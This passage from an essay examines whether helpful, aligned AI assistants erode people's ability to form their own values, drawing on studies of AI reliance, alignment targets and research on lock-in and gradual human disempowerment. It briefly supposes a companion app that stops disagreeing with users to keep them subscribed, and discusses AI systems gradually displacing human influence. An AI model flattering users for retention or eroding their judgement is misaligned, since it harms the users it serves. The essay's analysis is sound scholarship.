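|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

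That would be reassuring, but the study is a weak test of whether doctors lose skill by using AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case it could not have weakened their skills much. The less experienced doctors' scores suggest that they did rely on it. But several of them performed few examinations in the last phase, and they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide a loss of skill. It is plausible that professionals who use AI lose some unaided skill, but the evidence does not yet establish that they do.

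### Help that people keep the benefit of

Hints from AI can also improve how people perform afterwards. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help. The difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT taught better than the tutors.

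Other researchers report benefits from similar restrictions. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI was not allowed to supply answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. It concluded that such a system can support students' ability to manage their own learning, which is closer to agency than a test score is, but called for longer follow-up. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* found higher grades among pharmacy students after their college introduced AI tutors limited to instructors' material. This evidence is weaker because the study compared different year groups, and other things might also have changed between them.

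Training with AI may even help some doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. They compared only six doctors, so differences between the doctors themselves could easily explain the result.

AI can also help people think together. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on social and political questions. Each member of a group wrote an opinion, the AI drafted a statement they might agree on, the members criticized the draft, and the AI revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups' views often moved closer together.

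This is the most relevant of the favourable results, because political questions involve values and have no answer key. The procedure also meets the first condition for supporting thought, since people state their own view before the AI writes anything and can change what it writes. It is less clear whether it meets the second, because people can reach agreement without reasoning better, and a group that agrees with a mediator's help may be no better at settling its next argument alone.

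Many students would like AI to help the way the hints did. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 49 students at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland, who had to discuss whether AI changes what it means to learn. Of these essays, 39 linked relying on AI to thinking less, and 26 described at least one way AI could support thinking, such as asking questions or giving feedback without the solution. Eight described AI that deepened the student's thinking.

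These reports show what students believe, or what they thought would make a good essay. Nobody measured how much thinking the students did, and Favero and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to other students. Students' accounts of their own AI use may also be unreliable. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which a fifth of the students in a philosophy course relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. The Swiss essays suggest that some seventeen-year-olds can tell whether AI is supporting their thinking or replacing it, at least when a teacher asks them to write about it, but they don't show that these students choose support when an assignment is due.

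### From right answers to values

The argument's third premise is that useful AI tends to damage the processes through which people form values. Inferring this from these experiments requires assuming that people treat advice about what to value as they treat advice about a puzzle, and that forming values is a skill that fades or fails to develop without practice.

The first assumption could be wrong in either direction. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no attachment to the price of the ball, but Joan has known her father all her life, so she may resist bad advice about him more than she would resist a wrong sum. But the feedback that helped participants reject wrong answers doesn't exist for values, so Joan will get no message that she was wrong to put her health before her duty. She can ask herself later whether she is satisfied, but the advice may have changed what satisfies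 her. The study of Claude conversations found that people do ask for such advice, but nobody has measured how they weigh it against their own view with anything close to the precision of the puzzle experiments.

Shaw and Nave could also detect surrender only because they knew which answers were false. If an assistant told the student to care more about security than adventure, and she agreed, an observer couldn't tell from her answer whether she had thought about it, and the error rate, the main measure in the puzzle experiments, wouldn't help.

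The second assumption is harder to judge. A student who stops doing word problems gets little practice at them elsewhere, and a doctor who stops searching for polyps gets none. Judging what matters may be different because people do it all day. Even if an assistant chooses the career student's job, she still has to decide whether to forgive a friend and whether to visit her aunt, which could keep her judgement in practice. But practice with these smaller decisions might not prepare her for one about her whole life.

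These studies were also much shorter than the thirteen years over which the student's reliance grew. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions each, the students in Turkey had four sessions, and the Polish study compared periods of about three months. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference in AI's effects by how long students used it, but it only covered use in courses. Over thirteen years, small effects could build up, or people could notice the problem and change their habits.

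These experiments support a possible mechanism. When AI supplies the result of mental work, people often do less of that work themselves, and they may be no less confident. When it supplies hints, they can learn from it. Some of this probably applies to questions about how to live, but the third premise asserts a general tendency, for which the evidence is still indirect.

### A trial that would measure value formation

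A better test would follow people while they are working out what they want. Researchers could recruit seventeen-year-olds who have not decided what to do after school and randomly assign them to three groups for two years. One group would have an assistant that recommends subjects, courses and jobs. Another would have an assistant with the same model and information, but it would ask for their view first and never recommend anything. The third would have ordinary careers advice and whatever AI they already use, since researchers can't realistically keep them away from it. The researchers would check the facts both assistants gave, to rule out factual errors as an explanation for the results.

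The main outcome should be whether participants' own judgement could still change their plans. It could not be which values they ended up with, because no set of values is the correct one. At the end of the two years, the researchers would switch off all recommendations and give each participant a true and relevant new fact, as one could with the career student. Interviewers who did not know which group she was in would ask how much the fact mattered to her, what she would give up because of it, and what else could change her mind. They would interview her again three months later, because a loss that disappears after a few weeks without AI is much less serious than one that remains.

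Interviews favour people who talk well, so the researchers would also need to record what participants did. They could count the jobs and subjects each participant tried and dropped, and check whether she changed her plans when a new fact conflicted with something she had said was important to her. They could also show her the conversations that led to her career choice and ask whether she still stood by that choice.

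Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose 60 percent of people with ordinary advice could weigh the new fact well, and researchers wanted to detect a fall to 50 percent. By the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), they would need about 390 people in each group. If a third dropped out, they would have to start with about 580 per group, or roughly 1,750 altogether. They would need more if they assigned whole schools to each group to keep friends from sharing assistants across groups.

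If the group with recommendations weighed the new fact as well as the others did, the third premise would look much weaker, at least for ordinary use by young people. If they did worse and had not recovered three months later, the premise would have the direct evidence it now lacks. A difference between the groups using the two assistants would also suggest that the recommendations caused the problem, since the model and the information were the same. But the participants would be nineteen when the trial ended, which may be too early to detect the effect. The student in the example was still testing her assistant's advice at that age and had stopped by thirty.

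## Whether full alignment would protect agency, and why agency matters

Suppose this trial found that people who had used the recommending assistant for two years could no longer weigh a new fact about their own futures. A critic could accept that result and still deny that aligned AI weakens agency. The critic could argue that people value thinking for themselves, so an assistant that weakens their ability to do so fails to give them what they value and is therefore misaligned. On this view, its developers specified the wrong target, a familiar mistake in the field, and should specify a better one.

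### Two uses of "aligned"

Some people call a system aligned if it reliably pursues the target its makers gave it and has no other goal. The student's assistant is aligned in this sense. So is a companion app whose owner has set it to keep subscribers. The app learns that they stay longer if it never disagrees with them, so it stops disagreeing, and it hides nothing from its owner. People who use the word this way can agree that the app harms its users, but they will blame the target its owner chose.

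Others call a system aligned only if it is good for the people it affects. If agency is part of what is good for people, then the claim that a fully aligned system can weaken it is false by definition. Defining alignment this way doesn't help the student; it only means that her developer can't prove the assistant is aligned by showing that it obeys her and that she is satisfied.

Much of the dispute goes away once people say what a system is aligned with. Both sides can agree that the app is aligned with its owner, not its users, and that the student's assistant serves her expressed preferences, which may harm her considered interests. They can still disagree about whether developers aim for anything broader than expressed preferences, and whether a broader target would protect her.

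*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. The researchers had expected papers on this subject to discuss what values are, and added a question about it to their scoring sheet when they saw how few did. Their sample ends in 2024 and favours this result, because they drew it from papers that cited four influential works, at least three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. Still, the review suggests that alignment research has not usually aimed at the target the critic considers better.

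The critic could say this proves her point, since researchers who specify values badly should learn to specify them well. But this mistake is unusually hard to notice. Unlike King Midas, who finds out at dinner that he asked for the wrong thing, the student doesn't find out, because she is losing the ability she would need to notice the mistake.

An aligned assistant could also weaken the agency of people who value thinking for themselves, because they value other things too. Suppose the student likes making up her own mind but usually likes a free evening slightly more. An assistant that weighs the two exactly as she does will spare her the effort nearly every time. Each decision is right by her own standards, but after ten years she may be unable to do without the assistant. To avoid this, the alignment target would have to include the long-term effect on her as well as what she wants each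 evening.

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known target of this broader kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

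To extrapolate someone's volition, an AI would work out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. It would also take into account how people influence one another as they grow, since a person who did all her thinking in a padded cell would reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the result can be unreliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. The extrapolated person might want any of several things.
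- Muddle is self-contradiction. She might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her now. She might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

The AI would do this for all of humanity and act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, it would keep their options open and wait. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be killed by a runaway AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

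Yudkowsky hoped that this target would leave people in charge. He guessed that they would want the AI to give civilization emergency first aid but not to do humanity's work or decide its future. But he refused to write any rights into the target, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten. Whether the target protects agency therefore depends on what people's extrapolated selves want. If most of them would choose a comfortable life in which someone else does the thinking, the AI would have no reason to prevent it.

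The proposal was also not meant for products like the student's assistant. According to Arbital, it is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and Yudkowsky rejected a version that serves each individual's volition separately, at least as a starting point. For one person helping another, he recommended a stricter rule of never extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. That rule would protect the student at seventeen, when she argues with the assistant's advice, but not at thirty, when she readily agrees with all of it.

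### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, rather than people's preferences, because preferences change and conflict. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate the standards, and following them wouldn't depend on forecasting anyone's wishes. A narrow tool would follow criteria for its particular task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant is.

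People already judge professionals this way. A careers adviser who told a client what to do every month for thirteen years, and left her unable to decide anything, would be a bad adviser even if the client adored the adviser. If people held AI assistants to the same standard, the student's assistant would fail it. The standard also wouldn't weaken as the student came to care less about thinking for herself, which is an advantage over any target based on her preferences.

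But an assistant isn't obviously an adviser. An executive's secretary is good at his job partly because the executive never has to think about flights, and a valet may choose his employer's clothes for forty years without wronging him. The people who negotiate the ideal of a good AI assistant could decide it should be like the valet. They might be more likely to do so if they had all grown up with such assistants.

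### Values with more structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that the problem is how AI systems represent values. A list of preferences records that someone ranks her career above her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or family pressure. A written instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper recommends "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without deciding what anyone says.

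Such a model can restrict which values it counts. It might include only things that are part of living well and exclude things, such as wealth, that are merely a means to something else. It might require that a value be connected to a choice someone actually faced, or that it hold up from many points of view. It might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an error or reconciling two conflicting values. Someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first.

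One method treats values as the things people pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to, because of the Bible. After reflection, they paid attention to whether she had chances to talk to trusted mentors and to connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought both the process and the result were fair.

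This approach is more likely to detect what goes wrong for the student. Suppose that at eighteen she judges jobs by whether they would let her comfort frightened people, and by thirty she judges them by whether the assistant expects her to be satisfied. A system that only tracks preferences would record a change in how she ranks jobs. A thick model could flag the change as a decline, because the new standard corrects no mistake in the old one and leaves out what she used to care about.

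Even so, noticing that her values have declined does not by itself protect her ability to form them. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes "value-stewardship agents" that would help people pursue lasting values and avoid plans that would erode them. Such an agent could remember that the student cares about comforting people and recommend the right jobs every time. It would keep her values intact, but she would not be looking after them herself. The paper also describes thick models as mostly theoretical so far.

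The critic is right that a target can include agency. All of these could, but only if someone adds it or the people whose wishes or judgements define the target want it.

### Reflection that someone else does

Targets that rely on what a person would want after reflection have another problem, because the answer depends on how the reflection goes. Suppose an assistant could simulate the student thinking about her future for a year. In one simulation, she spends the spring with a hospice nurse and the autumn with a trial lawyer, and decides to become a nurse. In another, she meets the lawyer first, which leads her to see injustice throughout the hospice, and she decides on law. Both simulated students have the same information, but each thinks the other misunderstood what mattered.

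The assistant could try to find out which order of experiences the student would choose if she thought carefully, but her choice would also depend on how she thought about it. The assistant can't rely on a simulated student's approval of the way she reflected either, because a simulation that included a year with the group that recruited Nina would probably leave her grateful.

A designer could avoid the circle by specifying the ideal conditions in advance. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticizes a proposal of this kind by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*. Sunstein favours AI "Choice Engines" that steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of behavioural biases, while leaving every option open. The essay objects that the system has to decide what counts as a bias. If a woman spends her savings on a year in Lisbon, she may lack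 self-control, or she may value spending that year there while she is young more than her pension. If the engine corrected her, she would feel she was becoming more rational, even if she was only becoming more like its model of her. Carroll and colleagues raised the same problem with privileged reward, since someone has to choose the privileged state.

Yudkowsky also noticed that defining wisdom as whatever a person would call wisdom if she were wiser is circular. His solution was to start with the person as she is, give her more knowledge and time to think, ask that version of her what wisdom is, and repeat the process from there. This gives the extrapolation a starting point, but makes the choice of starting point very important. If the assistant starts with the student at thirty and simulates her thinking harder, it may just simulate her asking the assistant more questions.

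He also has a good answer to the disagreement between the nurse and the lawyer. If the simulations diverge, the spread is high, and the AI should leave the matter open. A person's possible selves are likely to diverge on the choice of a career, so the AI would often leave that decision to the student.

But if she chooses nursing in 95 of 100 simulations, the assistant has good grounds to say that she would want this on reflection, even though she hasn't yet reflected and reached that conclusion herself. Similarly, if Tom's Latin teacher had correctly predicted, when Tom was fourteen, that he would come to love Ovid, Tom would still have had to read the poems to develop that love.

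The assistant also has no easy way to use the answer. If it tells her, she may accept nursing without thinking about it. If it quietly makes nursing easier to choose, it is steering her without her knowledge. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about humanity as a whole. He thought an AI that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them, and that people should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day ask their extrapolated selves a question and hear that "the only answering procedure you know is asking your volition".

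Perhaps the assistant should use the simulation to find out what kind of help she wants, rather than which career she would choose. If her reflective self would want her to make that choice alone, a fully aligned assistant would let her. This is the best version of the critic's case. Its weakness is that the simulated student has already deliberated. Now that she knows the answer, she might look back on a year of doubt and say that the real student should be spared it. Whether she would be right depends on what a person loses by not deliberating, even if that person is content.

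### Faculties that grow by use

John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859). A person who lets the world choose his plan of life, he argued, needs only the ability to imitate, as apes do. Someone who chooses for himself must observe, foresee, gather information, judge, and have the self-control to keep to his decision. Mill thought that these faculties, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". He granted that a person might be guided onto a good path without any of them, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, try cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing men and women with them would be a considerable loss.

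*On Liberty* also argues that people should be left alone because they know and care more about their own circumstances than anyone else does. Cosmos Institute points out that Sunstein relies on this argument, which weakens when an AI knows better. The argument about faculties doesn't weaken in this way, because the student gets no practice when the assistant chooses for her, however much it knows about her. The essay adds that deference can reinforce itself. The better the assistant's judgement is compared with hers, the more sensible it is for her to defer, and the more she defers, the further hers falls behind.

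As an empirical claim, Mill's argument faces the same doubt as the experiments on mathematics and medicine, because judgement about how to live may not fade the way the skills they tested can. Mill also needs to explain why the faculties matter. If they matter because a person may need them one day, a perfectly reliable assistant removes most of the reason to keep them. Mill clearly thought they were also valuable in themselves, but the chapter offers little to persuade a reader who disagrees.

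### A machine that lives someone's life

Robert Nozick tried to show that most people do share something like it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted. She would float in a tank, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. If he is right, a life can lack something important even if it feels perfect.

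This undermines the idea that the student's satisfaction settles the matter, but unlike in the tank, her job, her friends and any patients she has are real. Her assistant is closer to another device that Nozick discusses in the same passage, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced herself. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. Her assistant does this only in part, since it chooses her work but she does the work herself.

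People may also refuse to plug into the experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Many preferred to stay. This makes people's refusal to plug in weaker evidence that they value reality for its own sake. For the same reason, the student's reluctance to give up her assistant is weaker evidence that life with it is better.

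### Being able to choose

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well a person is doing by her capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both eat as little, but the person who is fasting could eat. Sen also argued that contentment is a poor measure of how people are doing, because their preferences adapt to their circumstances. *Full-Stack Alignment* cites a formal account of AI assistance that builds on this approach and distinguishes trivial benefits from help that advances a person's life plans.

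Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the plan of one's life. She argues that governments should secure such capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them. If the student can think through her future but prefers not to, she is like someone who is fasting. She still has the capability and has no obvious complaint. If she has lost the ability, she is like someone who is starving, except that she doesn't feel the lack.

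This explains what a contented person can lose without claiming that everyone should spend their free time deliberating. It is also easier to test than Mill's ideal of character, since researchers could find out whether she can weigh a new fact about her future. But an unused ability may not last. If Mill is right that judgement needs exercise, a person who chooses not to use hers for long enough will lose it, and nobody can secure the capability for her without getting her to use it now and then. Nussbaum accepts this for children and allows governments to require the activity itself, as they do with compulsory schooling, but that may cover the student only at seventeen and not at thirty.

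### The case for letting the assistant choose

Welfarists hold that the only thing that matters in itself is how well people's lives go for them, which many identify with happiness or with getting what one wants. On either view, the student is doing very well. Agency has usually been useful, because people who couldn't think for themselves ended up serving someone else's interests, so it is unsurprising that people treasure it and feel uneasy about a life without it. But that unease responds to ordinary dangers, which the example removes by assuming that the assistant is honest, accurate and loyal.

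The welfarist can also point to how people left to themselves can marry the wrong person, borrow at terrible rates and spend thirty years in jobs they hate. Although Cosmos Institute opposes Choice Engines, it describes a man who eats sensibly all day but overeats at ten in the evening, and a system that rearranges his choices at that hour and otherwise leaves him alone. It would be hard to argue that overeating is good for his faculties. Mill's ideal may appeal most to people who have had the time and education to enjoy making decisions.

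Having to choose can also hurt. In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar studied parents in the United States and France whose newborns were on life support. The American parents had to decide whether to end it, while in France the doctors decided. People felt worse when they made the decision than when doctors made it, yet they also disliked the idea of giving up the choice. A single mother with two jobs might find even much smaller decisions a burden, and be grateful to an assistant that chose her electricity contract and her children's dentist.

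This is a strong reason to let people hand over decisions of that kind. It is a weaker reason to hand over the question of what to live for, because someone who no longer has to choose an electricity contract has more energy for that question. But the two kinds of decision can't always be separated, because the hardest decisions, which people most want to be spared, are often the ones that form them.

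The welfarist's main argument works if a person's contentment is all that matters. Anyone who thinks life in Nozick's experience machine would be bad has already rejected that view, though they don't have to agree with Mill about how much deliberation a good life needs.

### If she says no

Protecting the student's agency poses a dilemma. If agency matters only because people want it, then an assistant that gives ease to people who prefer it is serving them well. If agency matters whether or not people want it, then protecting it can mean overriding them. Suppose a developer makes the assistant ask for the student's own view before it gives advice, and it keeps asking after she tells it to stop. She could fairly call that paternalism and object that it disregards the judgement it is meant to respect.

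Appealing to what she wanted earlier repeats the problem of Alice and the fast food. Even if she had told the assistant at seventeen never to let her stop thinking for herself, someone would still have to decide whether that instruction, now thirteen years old, outranks the one from this morning. The appeal also doesn't help a person who never gave such an instruction.

Mill firmly opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but he made a narrower exception. He thought no one should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. The student's case would begin to resemble this one if years of reliance made her permanently unable to judge for herself, but not if she could recover in a few months, and nobody knows which would happen.

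The dilemma is also less severe than it looks, because people can do a lot for someone without overriding her. A friend who thinks the student is losing something valuable can tell her so and explain why without taking away her phone. A company can decline to sell an assistant that makes people's major decisions, just as a tutor can decline to write a pupil's essay, although this is closer to coercion if every company does it or the law requires it. Adults already insist on practice that children would happily skip. So a person can believe that agency matters whether or not anyone wants it, and still conclude that, with a competent adult, this belief entitles him only to persuade.

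The friend may fail to persuade the student. She might listen, understand him, and say that she has had thirteen good years and would like thirteen more. He can still think she is wrong. But if she weighed his reasons and they could have changed her mind, she has just done what he feared she no longer could. If she asks the assistant what it thinks of his argument, he has more reason to worry, but he still has no right to answer for her.

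## From individual habits to a loss for humanity

If the student keeps her assistant, the loss is mostly hers. Millions of people could make the same choice without endangering humanity. Their assistants might make some of them more cautious and others less so, and people who still judged for themselves could help the rest. The argument's fifth premise therefore depends on the losses adding up until too few people who still judge for themselves are left to repair them.

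*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. People might survive this and even prosper. Handing decisions to AI does not meet the definition by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or take the decisions back.

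### Models that learn from the people they influence

Developers train language models on what people write and which answers they prefer. People use the models, and some of them change their minds. The next models then learn from these changed people. If V(t) is the values people hold at time t and M(t) is the model they use, then

V(t + 1) = f(V(t), M(t))

M(t + 1) = g(V(t + 1)).

People's next values depend on their present values and the present model, and the next model depends on those new values.

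Suppose two equally large groups disagree about how much adults owe their ageing parents. On a scale from 0 to 100, group A puts the duty at 20 and group B puts it at 80. Both use the same model, whose advice reflects the average of its training data. Group A writes more online and supplies three quarters of the data, so the model's position is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35. With each new version, both groups move a fifth of the way towards the model:

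| Versions so far | Group A | Group B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 35 |
| 1 | 23 | 71 | 35 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 49.7 | 35 |
| 10 | 33.4 | 39.8 | 35 |

After ten versions, the gap between the groups has fallen from 60 to about 6. Both are approaching 35, although the average person started at 50. The average fell because Group A wrote more, without anyone deciding that people should feel less duty to their parents.

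The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the model gives one averaged answer instead of describing both views, and that both groups trust it equally. Its most important assumption is that nothing renews the original difference. Suppose instead that group B lives in large households and group A in small ones, and that this experience pulls each group a tenth of the way back to its starting point with each version of the model. The groups would then settle at 30 and 50, and the old difference would return if they stopped using the model.

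Developers can't break the loop just by cleaning their data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) contrasts the loop with model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose information about the original human data. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out AI-generated text or paying people to write something new. But if Joan spends a year discussing her father with her assistant and then writes an essay by hand about what she owes him, the assistant has influenced the essay even though it is human data.

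*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related loop for factual beliefs. In its model, each person starts with an independent clue about a fact, then learns from other people and from an AI system that keeps retraining on people's beliefs. The researchers judge the result by how close the group's beliefs come to the average of all the original clues. If the system updates slowly enough, developers can weight its training data so that it helps across a wide range of societies. If it updates too quickly, they can't do this reliably, because the system mostly takes in beliefs it has just influenced. Giving extra weight to a minority's beliefs can help when the minority and majority are moderately segregated, but may stop helping when they are highly segregated.

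In the earlier model of Joan's personal assistant, faster updating was better because it let the assistant keep up with her. A system that serves everyone can update too fast, because it then repeats the population's current view back to people before they have had time to think independently. But values have no equivalent of the average of clues, which is the right answer in this model, so the result doesn't show that a society whose values converge has made a mistake.

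### Evidence of collective lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of loop could entrench false beliefs or harmful values across a whole population. By lock-in they mean that some ideas become dominant and persist while the alternatives fade or vanish. They supported the hypothesis with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations.

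In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes her own measurements, tells the AI what she believes, and hears back a summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief. She therefore counts her evidence twice, becomes too confident, and passes that confidence back to the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. If

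(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the probability that the group settles on the truth is zero, however many measurements people take.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The weights needed are even smaller for a system with millions of users, but a system that learns from more people may also give each of them less weight. If it averages their beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also caution that the condition need not hold for very large groups, because people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows. In the model, double counting can be disastrous, but whether it would be in practice depends on how much people trust AI, which the researchers didn't measure.

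In the simulations, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions based on posts from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future young people. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions and the simulated people revised theirs. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

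In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started near the middle on average and ended around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have kept them near the middle, so something about how the language model rewrote opinions probably pushed them towards the extreme. Real people might not respond that way. They also talk to each other and learn new facts, which the simulated people could not do.

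The real data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 held through a public website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion that users mentioned. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

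These results are weak evidence for lock-in. A person can mention fewer moral topics without changing any moral view, for example because she starts using the model for work. A new version's answers may also differ for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users, so a change that coincides with a new version doesn't show that the whole feedback loop was operating. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, call their evidence preliminary, and recommend randomized trials. They suggest that the increases may reflect people learning to use the models in more varied ways.

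### Culture and the people who carry it

A society's values also depend on which stories, customs and arguments survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even without an AI takeover. It also argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

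Their argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A way of settling quarrels may survive because the villages that use it do well, and a custom that ruins its village tends to disappear with it. This limits how harmful a culture can become, but only loosely, since slavery lasted for centuries. If AI systems write most of the stories, choose who sees them and increasingly talk to each other, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, even if they don't benefit people.

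As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern can pass from one model to another through human culture, but Sydney's spread still depended on people finding it fascinating.

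An assistant that serves its user also keeps some of that dependence. Nobody has to listen to an AI's songs, and people who get bored of them can stop. This protection weakens if the same systems also shape what people enjoy. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture could even flourish while losing influence. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have more ways than ever to make and share traditional art but remain marginalized in the states where they live.

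*Reframing AI Loss of Control* locates the danger in how AI filters the ideas from which humanity's goals emerge. Conversation, gossip, newspapers and trade used to do this filtering, and recommender systems and language models now do some of it. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of X. Turning on the site's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change remained after they returned to a chronological feed. This is good evidence that a filter's influence can outlast its use. But the paper describes many social media algorithms as built for engagement, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an assistant that faithfully serves its user.

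AI may also affect whether people can judge the ideas that reach them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* notes that a new AI system's users developed some of their abilities while using earlier systems. In its hypothetical hospital, junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations, while their seniors lose the habit of reading scans alone. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from these confirmations. A hospital can preserve the skill of reading scans unaided by having seniors teach it to juniors, but once no senior has the skill, nobody there can teach it. A temporary change in how people train could therefore have permanent effects. The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose skills like this.

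### Losing variety, speed or the ability to correct mistakes

Warnings about lock-in often conflate three outcomes. People's values could become more alike or change more slowly, or people could lose the ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

More similar values are sometimes an improvement, as with the now nearly universal condemnation of slavery. When a good idea disappears, someone can find it in a book or think of it again, and persuade others. Variety is still useful, because people with different values notice different problems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that societies have been resilient partly because their institutions fail for unrelated reasons. If most institutions rely on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

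Slower change could do great harm. In the earlier illustration, the assistant slowed the change in Joan's values to about 29 percent of its usual speed. If a whole society's values slowed by as much, a moral reform that would have taken thirty years would take about a hundred, and two or three generations would suffer for it. But the reform would still come, unless something irreversible happened first, such as a nuclear war that the society was too slow to care about preventing.

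Losing the ability to correct mistakes differs from the other two outcomes because people need that ability to undo them. Suppose nearly everyone comes to believe that old people belong in institutions, and the old people are miserable there. For this to change, someone has to notice their misery, judge that it matters, and convince others. If people respond to each new report of misery by asking their assistants what to think, and the assistants have learned from a society that accepts the arrangement, the reports may change nothing. A society can't test its values the way a hospital can check biopsies to find out whether its AI misses tumours. Waiting wouldn't help either, because people would gather more evidence without getting better at weighing it.

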